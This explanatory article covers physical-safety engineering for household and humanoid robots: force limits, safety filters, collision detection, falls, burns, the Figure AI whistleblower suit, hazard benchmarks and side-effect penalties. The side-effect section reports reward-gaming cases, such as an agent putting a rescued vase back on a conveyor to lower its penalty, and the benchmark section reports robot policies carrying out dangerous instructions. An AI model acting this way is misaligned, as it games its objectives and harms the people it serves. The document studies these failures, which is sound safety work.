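Lifting a one-kilogram plate by 30 centimetres takes 2.9 joules, about a hundred times the model's limit for the face. A single energy tank small enough to protect a face would run out almost as soon as the lift began. Engineers can avoid this by setting separate limits for the arm's kinetic energy and the energy it uses for lifting. But the raised plate still stores the lifting energy, and would transfer it to someone's foot if the robot dropped it there.

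### Filters between the policy and the motors

A filter checks each command before it reaches the motors. If the predicted result is safe, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest command that is safe. One widely used type, the control barrier function, tightens the limit as the robot gets closer to trouble. If *d* is the distance to a person and *d_min* is the smallest distance the engineer will accept, the filter can require an approach speed of

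v ≤ γ × (d − d_min).

With γ set to 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 50 centimetres from the boundary, up to 0.2 metres per second at 10 centimetres, and not at all at the boundary. If the person stands still, an arm that starts outside the boundary never crosses it, whatever the policy commands.

This mathematical guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Pagliarani and colleagues list an accurate model of the robot, sensors that can observe what matters, a computer fast enough to keep up, and motors strong enough to carry out the correction. The filter may also find no safe command, for example when people are standing on both sides of the arm and moving away from one means approaching the other.

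Contact is harder still because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the equations that describe the arm change abruptly when it goes from moving freely to hitting, sticking or sliding. One proof often doesn't cover all these phases, so engineers may need one for each. Filters therefore give their clearest guarantees about avoiding contact, but power and force limiting needs a guarantee about what happens after contact begins.

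Pagliarani and colleagues suggest a statistical substitute. They define a safety margin as

ρ = 1 − F / F_max,

so a force of 100 newtons against a limit of 140 leaves a margin of 0.29. The robot predicts a cautious lower bound on this margin for each action and acts only if the bound is above zero. Otherwise it falls back on something predefined, such as stopping. Testers check that the true margin drops below the bound in no more than a chosen share of trials. If they choose 1%, and each of 10,000 household robots makes one such contact a day, the method would still permit up to 100 overloads a day.

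Filters can also take limits from instructions in ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an instruction not to exceed 5 newtons on a cable, which software translates into a formal constraint for the safety layer. In a home, this would let someone tell the robot to be careful of a sore wrist. But the safety layer then depends on a language model to interpret the instruction, when its purpose was to avoid depending on such a model. A sensible rule would let spoken instructions lower a limit but never raise it.

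### Detecting a collision from joint torques

Many cobots detect collisions through their joints, without needing a camera to see the person. The controller calculates the torque each motor should need for the current movement and compares it with the torque the joint sensors measure. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the robot stops or pulls back.

The calculation has to include the weight of whatever the robot is holding. If it leaves out a two-kilogram pan held 0.7 metres from the shoulder, the pan adds about 14 newton-metres of unexpected torque, which looks like a collision. Raising the threshold to 14 newton-metres to avoid false alarms makes the joint less sensitive to contact anywhere along the arm. If the upper arm then presses on someone at a point 10 centimetres from the shoulder joint, the force has to reach 140 newtons before that joint detects a collision, and a push directed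 straight at the joint produces no torque there.

The robot also has to react quickly. If it needs 20 milliseconds to detect the contact and brake, the table above implies that the force on a free hand or forehead has already peaked by then, and the force on a trapped hand is about to peak. This agrees fairly well with Svarny and colleagues' measurements of clamped collisions, where a touch-sensitive skin connected to the emergency stop cut the peak force by more than half. So detection is good at ending a squeeze but comes too late for most quick knocks. Only a lower speed or more padding can soften those.

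Collisions are harder to detect in household work than in most factory cells, because opening a drawer or wiping a table produces the same torques as bumping into somebody. Pagliarani and colleagues cite work in which touch sensors learned to distinguish intended contact from accidental collisions. The policy could also signal when it is about to make contact, but a detector that becomes less sensitive in response no longer protects against the policy's mistakes.

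### What enforcement costs

Zanella and colleagues observe that a robot could meet the standards by staying switched off. The practical question is how much work it can still do within the limits.

Some of the simulated trials described earlier give a rough idea of how much a force limit could reduce task success. If a safety layer had ended every trial in which the robot broke ISO's looser rule for brief contact, then in the stove task that Mensah and Kress-Gazit used, OpenVLA-OFT would have succeeded 34 times out of 50 instead of 49, and π0.5 38 times instead of 50. Under a flat limit of 140 newtons, they would have succeeded only 7 and 3 times, respectively. These are worst cases, since a layer that capped the force without ending the trial might still have let the robot press the button.

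In the nursing-bed simulation, enforcing force limits would have had a milder effect on the system that used scripted movements. It would have lost only 1 of its 102 successes under the full pain limits, but could have lost 23 under the stricter limits that He and colleagues preferred.

How much a safety layer reduces performance also depends on how often the policy makes it intervene. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a filter that acts only at the boundary may intervene abruptly and reduce performance when the robot keeps trying unsafe movements. They want safety to shape the policy from the start, which training on safe successes tries to do.

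For an arm bolted to a table, the sixth premise is mostly sound. Capping the arm's speed limits the force of the initial impact, and capping its torque limits how hard it can squeeze someone afterward. Neither cap requires anyone to understand the network. This holds for blunt contact with people who aren't moving fast, and the caps leave the arm slow and unable to lift much.

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

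That reasoning assumes that a robot is harmless once it stops. This is nearly true of an ordinary robot arm, because pressing the emergency stop button cuts the power and the brakes hold the arm in place. But a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power can drop it on the person who pressed the button.

A simple calculation shows how bad this could be. Treat a humanoid 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kilograms as a rigid pole that tips over from its feet. By the time its head has dropped to a height of one metre, about level with the chest of someone sitting in a chair, the head is moving at

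v = √(3gL(1 − cos θ)) ≈ 4.5 metres per second.

Here *L* is the robot's height, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and θ is the angle through which it has fallen. The effective mass at the top of such a pole is a third of its total mass, or 20 kilograms. ISO's collision model then gives a force of about 2,600 newtons on the chest, more than nine times the 280-newton limit for a brief blow. The model isn't accurate at such forces, since it implies that the chest would compress by 10 centimetres, and a real robot would crumple at the joints. But no plausible correction would bring the force down to the limit.

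The usual caps don't work for the legs either. A 60-kilogram robot standing on one foot presses on the floor with about 590 newtons, so its leg motors have to be strong enough to crush a hand. A robot that stumbles may also need to step or swing an arm faster than its speed limit allows, and blocking that movement can cause a fall. The safety layer therefore has to let the balance controller override some of its limits, and in many humanoids a learned policy does at least part of the balancing.

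ISO is drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs or balance on wheels. In June 2026, the draft was at stage 30.20, which means the committee had begun consulting its members. A public enquiry and final approval normally come before publication. A separate second part will cover how companies should integrate these robots into a workplace.

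The draft does not cover household robots. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other places. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel a human operator controls entirely, so it would not cover a humanoid that someone steers through a house by remote control.

Agility's answer is to lower the robot before it can fall. According to Tangermann, Digit 5 continuously monitors its surroundings for people and moves out of the way, stops or sits down when it detects them. In the company's promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, told Ars Technica that the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

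Kneeling removes much of the danger because it brings the robot's weight nearer the ground before anyone is close enough to be underneath. The robot needs working sensors, computers and motors to kneel, so kneeling protects people much better during a planned stop than during a sudden failure.

Kneeling in time also requires space. Suppose the robot takes two seconds to get down and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The person covers 3.2 metres in that time, and a robot 1.7 metres tall could topple across a further 1.7, so it would have to start kneeling when the person was almost five metres away. This may work in a warehouse aisle, but people at home would come that close so often that a household robot following the same rule would spend most of the evening kneeling.

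The sixth premise is therefore doubtful for a robot that balances. Engineers can keep its hands within a force limit, but no layer can guarantee that the whole machine stays within one.

### A lighter robot for the home

Another approach is to make the robot lighter, so that its mistaken movements carry less energy. The company 1X says its home humanoid, NEO, weighs about 30 kilograms, roughly half as much as many industrial humanoids. NEO has a soft outer body, and its motors pull on tendons, which lets the joints yield when something pushes against them.

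Halving the robot's weight lowers the force of a collision by only about a fifth. In the pole calculation, a 30-kilogram robot of the same height falls just as fast, and the force on the chest drops from about 2,600 newtons to 2,000. If the robot walks into somebody at one metre per second, ISO's half-mass rule gives about 520 newtons, compared with 655 for the heavier machine, and both are well over the limit of 280. The soft body should lower these forces further, perhaps by a lot, but we can't calculate how much from the formula.

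A light robot can still be strong. 1X says that NEO can lift about 70 kilograms. That takes nearly 690 newtons, almost five times the force ISO allows for slow contact with the chest. A tendon-driven arm may hit gently but still squeeze hard if nothing limits its torque.

These are the maker's figures, and neither weight nor lifting capacity gives the force of a contact. To measure that, an independent laboratory would have to drive the robot's hands and body into the kind of force-measuring device that engineers use for cobots. It should also cut the power while the robot is standing and measure the force of the impact when it falls.

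### Gruendel v. Figure AI

The most detailed public account of how hard a humanoid can hit comes from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, sued the company in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning executives about its robots. Figure told CNBC that it fired him for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court.

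Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes Gruendel's claims about impact tests he says he ran on a Figure 02 robot in July 2025. He says the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". By his calculation, these forces were more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull.

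The two claims don't fit together if both refer to the head. ISO's limit for the forehead is 130 newtons, and twenty times that is 2,600. Results from cadaver tests vary widely, but researchers commonly use about 4,000 newtons as the force that fractures the forehead, and twice that would be 8,000. Some estimates for the thinner bone at the side of the head are nearer 2,000 newtons, but twice that is 4,000, still more than 2,600.

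The figures are consistent if Gruendel took his pain threshold from a tougher part of the body. ISO allows 420 newtons for a brief blow to the shoulder, and twenty times that is 8,400. The reading also depends on the instrument. In ISO's model of a forehead, a 15-kilogram arm would have to move at about 11 metres per second, or 40 kilometres an hour, to reach 8,000 newtons. Against a fixed instrument as stiff as the one gate testers use, it would reach the same reading at 2.9 metres per second. Without knowing the body region and the test set-up, nobody can tell whether the robot would fracture a skull. If the measurements are accurate, though, even the lowest of these readings is far above anything ISO permits.

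Gruendel also describes a near miss in which a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator beside an employee. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports a gash three quarters of an inch deep, but the complaint, as Gizmodo quotes it, gives a quarter of an inch, or about 6 millimetres. *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (Kalil, 2025) recounts another alleged incident, in which a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.

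The allegations about safety equipment bear more directly on the sixth premise. According to Kalil, the complaint alleges that the robots could not reliably sense people nearby and that Figure dropped the certification of an emergency stop. Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, adds the claim that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked. If this is true, the problem was the company's unwillingness to keep the safety layer, which better control theory would not have fixed.

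A trial may never settle the engineering questions, because the court would mainly have to decide why Figure dismissed Gruendel. According to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), one of the California laws he relies on presumes retaliation when a firm dismisses an employee within 90 days of a safety complaint, unless the firm can rebut it. Figure had not filed a response when Kalil wrote. It had introduced a successor to the Figure 02, with a softer covering, the month before Gruendel sued.

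A safety layer reduces how much people need to trust the policy, but they have to trust the manufacturer to install the layer and leave it on. The European Union's new machinery rules do little to ensure this, because they probably would not require an outside assessment of a conventional torque cap or emergency stop.

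## Harm that a force limit does not measure

Suppose the manufacturer installs the safety layer and leaves it on, and the robot never exceeds a force limit. It can still hurt people badly, because the seventh premise, that force captures the harm that matters, fails for many ordinary household accidents. Here are four that one robot arm might cause:

- It nudges a man's elbow with 10 newtons, and the coffee he is holding spills over his wrist.
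- It is carrying a paring knife, and the edge touches a woman's forearm with 5 newtons.
- It brushes past an 80-year-old with 30 newtons, and she falls backwards.
- It reaches quickly for a cup beside a guest without touching him. He jerks away and hits his head on a cupboard.

ISO allows 140 newtons for slow contact with the chest and 160 with the forearm muscle, so the arm stays far below these limits every time.

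Hard blows matter less at home than other accidents do. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites American figures in which falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning are the leading causes of preventable death in the home. A force limit does little to prevent any of them.

ISO's stalled machinery draft excludes sharp edges, hot surfaces and anything that follows the first contact, such as a fall or a heart attack. It refers engineers to ISO 13732-1 for hot surfaces but names no standard for knives or falls. Pagliarani and colleagues likewise write that sharp, hot, electrical and chemical hazards need criteria beyond their formula for contact force.

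### Burn thresholds

Heat already has a table of its own. ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2004), a draft of ISO 13732-1, defines the burn threshold as the surface temperature at which skin goes from no burn to a superficial partial-thickness burn after a given contact time. Such a burn usually destroys the outer layer of skin but spares the hair follicles and sweat glands. CENELEC's *Temperatures of hot surfaces likely to be touched* (2007), a guide from the European standards body for electrical equipment, gives these thresholds for longer contacts:

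| Material | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 8 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 51 °C | 48 °C | 43 °C |
| Ceramics, glass and stone | 56 °C | 48 °C | 43 °C |
| Plastics and wood | 60 °C | 48 °C | 43 °C |

Metal burns at a lower temperature because it delivers heat to the skin faster. When two thick bodies touch, the temperature where they meet is roughly

T = (b_skin·T_skin + b_object·T_object) / (b_skin + b_object),

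where *b* is the square root of a material's density times its thermal conductivity times its specific heat. With CENELEC's values and skin at 33 °C, steel at 60 °C heats the skin's surface to about 57 °C, while oak at 60 °C heats it to only 39 °C. CENELEC report that calculations of this type agree with measurements to within 2 or 3 °C for metals, but overestimate the safe temperature of very poor conductors.

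The burn thresholds for long contacts come from experiments on pigs, whose skin is much like ours. For short contacts, Siekmann used an instrument that records the temperature skin would reach on touching an object. He heated objects until the instrument showed the temperature at which the pigs' skin had burned, then measured the objects' temperature.

Engineers use the burn thresholds much as they use the pain limits. They convert what the body can tolerate into something they can measure on the machine, which is the robot's speed for pain and its surface temperature for burns. Duration matters for both, and the data are weakest for brief contacts. For contacts under ten seconds, ISO gives temperature ranges instead of single values, and it extrapolated the values for half a second.

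The burn thresholds are based on injury, whereas the force limits are supposed to be based on pain. According to the 2004 draft, pain was left out because there were too few data on pain from hot surfaces. A robot that met both standards could therefore cause more pain with heat than with pressure.

Unlike the force limits, the burn standard also covers children, older people and people with disabilities, mainly by adjusting the assumed contact time. CENELEC assumes that an adult pulls away from a hot surface within half a second to a second, a child of two to five within 4 seconds, and a child under two within 15. The permitted temperature is lower for longer contact, so the committee could set limits for toddlers without burn tests on them. This works because much of a toddler's risk comes from slow reflexes. It would not work for a knock on the head, which is over before anyone can react.

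These contact times apply only if the person is free to pull away. A metal joint at 55 °C should not burn an adult who touches it for a second, but it would if the robot pinned the adult's hand against it for a minute. A robot that helps someone out of bed needs a temperature limit based on how long it holds the person, regardless of how fast the person's reflexes are.

The burn thresholds are less useful for the spilled coffee. ISO lets engineers treat water like bare metal, so coffee at 70 °C is 19 degrees above the threshold for one minute of contact. But the thresholds assume that the surface stays hot, and a splash cools, though a soaked sleeve will hold it against the skin. CENELEC also set no limits for surfaces that have to be hot to do their job, like the sole of an iron, and a mug of coffee is also meant to be hot. A regulator could use the thresholds to decide which drinks and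 pans count as dangerous, and require the robot to keep its distance from anyone holding one.

### Sharp edges

A knife exceeds a pressure limit even at 5 newtons. If one centimetre of an edge 0.02 millimetres wide touches the skin, the pressure is 2,500 N/cm², about 14 times what ISO allows on the forearm muscle. To stay within the limit, the knife could press with no more than 0.36 newtons, the weight of about 37 grams, so in practice the limit bans contact.

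Even that figure has little to do with cutting, because the Mainz researchers measured pain with a blunt plunger. A blade cuts more easily when it slides. A table of force limits for knives would need separate entries for sharpness, angle and sliding speed, and a knife's sharpness changes with each use.

Toy safety rules avoid this problem by classifying the edge instead. The tester wraps tape around a steel rod, presses the rod against the edge with about 6 newtons and turns it once. If the edge cuts through the tape over a length of about 13 millimetres, it counts as sharp. A household robot could similarly have a list of sharp objects that it may not move while anyone is within reach, but it would still have to recognise those objects, even when they are covered, such as a paring knife under a napkin.

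### Falls

Very little force can make a standing person lose their balance. Take a woman who weighs 60 kilograms and can shift her weight back by only five centimetres before she tips. If the robot pushes steadily on her chest, 1.2 metres above the floor, it needs

F = 60 × 9.81 × 0.05 / 1.2 ≈ 25 newtons

to tip her, unless she leans into the push or takes a step. That is less than a fifth of ISO's limit for the chest. Most people do step, and most don't fall. Whether she does depends on how fast she can move her foot and on whether there is a rug behind her, neither of which a force gauge can record.

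*Video capture of the circumstances of falls in elderly people residing in long-term care* (Robinovitch, Feldman and colleagues, 2013) reports on 227 filmed falls by 130 residents of two Canadian care homes. The most common cause was shifting their weight badly, which accounted for 41% of the falls. Trips and stumbles caused 21%, and hits or bumps caused 11%. None of the falls involved robots, but the results suggest that a robot could cause falls as easily by parking in a hallway as by brushing against someone.

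Researchers could test pushes on older volunteers in safety harnesses and publish the results by age and height. The resulting limit would probably be too low to be useful, because it would have to protect someone who is already off balance. The machinery draft's 22-newton limit for frequent sustained contact would be barely low enough in the example above, though ISO based it on pain. A better rule would keep the robot out of the path of anyone walking unsteadily and prevent it from parking or leaving its load where people might trip.

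### Fright

A table for startle looks more feasible, because startle depends partly on the robot's speed and its distance from the person, which the robot controls. For *Expectable Motion Unit* (2022), Robin Kirschner and colleagues recorded how often 29 people jerked involuntarily near a moving robot arm at each combination of speed and distance. They then had the robot slow down whenever the expected frequency of jerks was above a chosen level. In a second experiment, this prevented the jerks in five cases out of six.

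So a committee could set a speed limit for each distance and state what share of people would still be startled, much as ISO's committee chose a share of people who would feel pain. Twenty-nine people are too few to set such a limit for everyone. People also get used to a robot, so a limit based on first encounters would be too strict for the owner after a month, but about right for a visitor or for someone with dementia, who may not remember the robot from one day to the next.

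Contact limits don't cover movements that frighten people without touching them. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that a single unexplained lunge can affect how people judge a robot more than many ordinary trials do. Most of the physical harm from a fright is also indirect, as when someone jerks away while holding a hot drink or standing at the top of the stairs.

### Tests of whether robots recognise danger

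Most of the rules suggested above depend on the robot detecting that a mug is hot or that a person is unsteady. Developers have begun to test this sort of ability, which they call semantic safety.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a VLA will carry out a dangerous instruction that it has the skill to perform. It pairs each of 51 risky simulated scenarios with a harmless version that requires nearly the same movements. For example, the robot may put a power bank on a tray in the harmless version and on a stovetop in the risky one. Without the harmless version for comparison, a clumsy robot that dropped the power bank would look cautious.

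In the main experiment, four vision-language-action models (VLAs) were trained on 1,000 demonstrations of harmless tasks. As they got better at those tasks, they also got better at dangerous versions, which were not in their training data. By the end, the policy π0 completed 36% of the harmless tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. It reached the point just before irreversible harm in 61% of the dangerous trials, which means that many of its apparent refusals were failed attempts.

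Chen and colleagues then ran π0 on a physical arm 100 times for each instruction, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby. They compared ordinary training with training that added an equal number of examples of the robot backing away from a dangerous task.

| Task on the physical arm | Harmless version completed | Dangerous version completed | Dangerous version completed after refusal training |
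|---|---|---|---|
| Hand an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Insert an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

Refusal training worked well, and the robot remained just as good at harmless tasks (47.4%). But the training examples came from the same kinds of scenarios as the tests, so the result doesn't show that the robot would refuse an unfamiliar danger. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs of tasks that look alike, such as handing a baby a toy and handing a baby a knife.

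Chen and colleagues also tried a separate vision-language model as a judge that could block the VLA's actions. It caught 93% of the dangers to people, with false alarms in 22% of the harmless cases. It caught none of the dangers to property, such as throwing away a wallet.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks mostly test the reasoning models that send instructions to a VLA. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, built from 500,000 situations drawn partly from hospital injury reports. The second, by Jindal and colleagues, is much smaller, but people checked every item. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images paired with rules about the robot's own limits, such as the heaviest object it can lift.

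The best models of September 2025 could name the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time. They did worse when they had to apply such knowledge. When asked to point to objects in an image while following a rule, they broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. When Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment at which someone could still prevent an accident in a video, its average error was as much as 0.75 seconds. A mug knocked off a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in about half that time, 0.39 seconds.

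Those models are now more than a year old. The latest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics ER 2. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to its tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. According to Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the new model can halt a humanoid when a person comes near and resume once the area is clear. In a separate test, the model had to find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and its average error was still 0.96 seconds. If a robot pours 40 millilitres a second, stopping that late would spill about 38 millilitres.

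Neither benchmark would catch all four accidents at the start of this section. "Bring me that cup" is a safe instruction, and a robot that refused it would be useless. The danger is in how the robot carries it out. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) makes the related criticism that testing whether a robot accepts or refuses a task is not enough to assess how it responds to risk.

### Negative side effects

AI researchers have a name for harm that a system does because its goal doesn't mention it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, call it a negative side effect. In their example, a robot gets a reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the room contains many other things, and nobody can list them all. They therefore consider penalising the robot for changing its surroundings at all:

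total reward = task reward − λ × impact,

where λ sets how much the impact counts.

Impact is hard to define. If the robot compares the room with how it looked at the start, it has a reason to stop people from changing things, and might put a guest's coat back on the hook as he tries to leave. Amodei and colleagues suggest instead comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing.

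*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures impact by what the robot has made impossible. Smashing a vase therefore carries a larger penalty than moving a chair, which someone can move back. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start can give the robot a reason to undo its own work. For example, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have destroyed it can collect the reward, then lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

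*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) instead proposes penalising actions that change how well the robot could pursue a set of other goals. The designer then doesn't have to describe every state of the room. But a cut on a guest's arm hardly affects what the robot can do next, so causing one could go unpenalised unless some of those goals depend on the guest's health.

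### One penalty or separate limits

A general penalty can cover harm that nobody thought to list. A robot might unplug an extension lead to vacuum under a bed when the lead also powers somebody's oxygen machine. The robot would have touched no one, so no table of forces, temperatures or edges would apply. A penalty for whatever the robot changes, compared with doing nothing, would at least count against unplugging the lead. This matters most for robots with open-ended tasks, because their makers can't foresee every contact, let alone every other way to do harm.

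Some evidence suggests that a crude impact measure works. *SafeVLA-Bench* has a rule against moving an uninvolved object by more than 5 millimetres, and π0.5 learned to break it less often with almost no loss of success. A robot trained this way might also be less likely to knock over a mug.

Separate limits prevent the robot from exceeding one to do its task better. Under a penalty, if burning someone loses the robot 5 points and serving dinner on time earns it 10, it scores higher by serving dinner and burning them. The designer can raise the penalty's weight, λ, but then the robot may refuse to chop an onion, which is as irreversible as cutting a finger. To make the finger count for more, the designer has to list different harms and weight each one, which the general penalty was meant to avoid. The damage scores in *OopsieVerse* are such a list for household objects.

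An outside inspector can also check a limit, such as 140 newtons of force or a surface temperature of 51 °C, without knowing anything about the robot's neural network. A safety layer beneath the policy can enforce many such limits. But no instrument measures a robot's overall effect on its surroundings, and a robot can avoid a side effect only if its model predicts it.

Separate limits seem a better basis than a general penalty for preventing harm to people, at least where someone can measure the hazard. That includes heat and probably the speed of a sudden reach, but knives need a rule about when the robot may carry them. A general penalty is still worth using in training because it might prevent some accidents that no limit covers. A regulator would have to judge the penalty by its results, for instance by having the robot do chores in a furnished test home for a month and then counting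 every change that nobody asked for.
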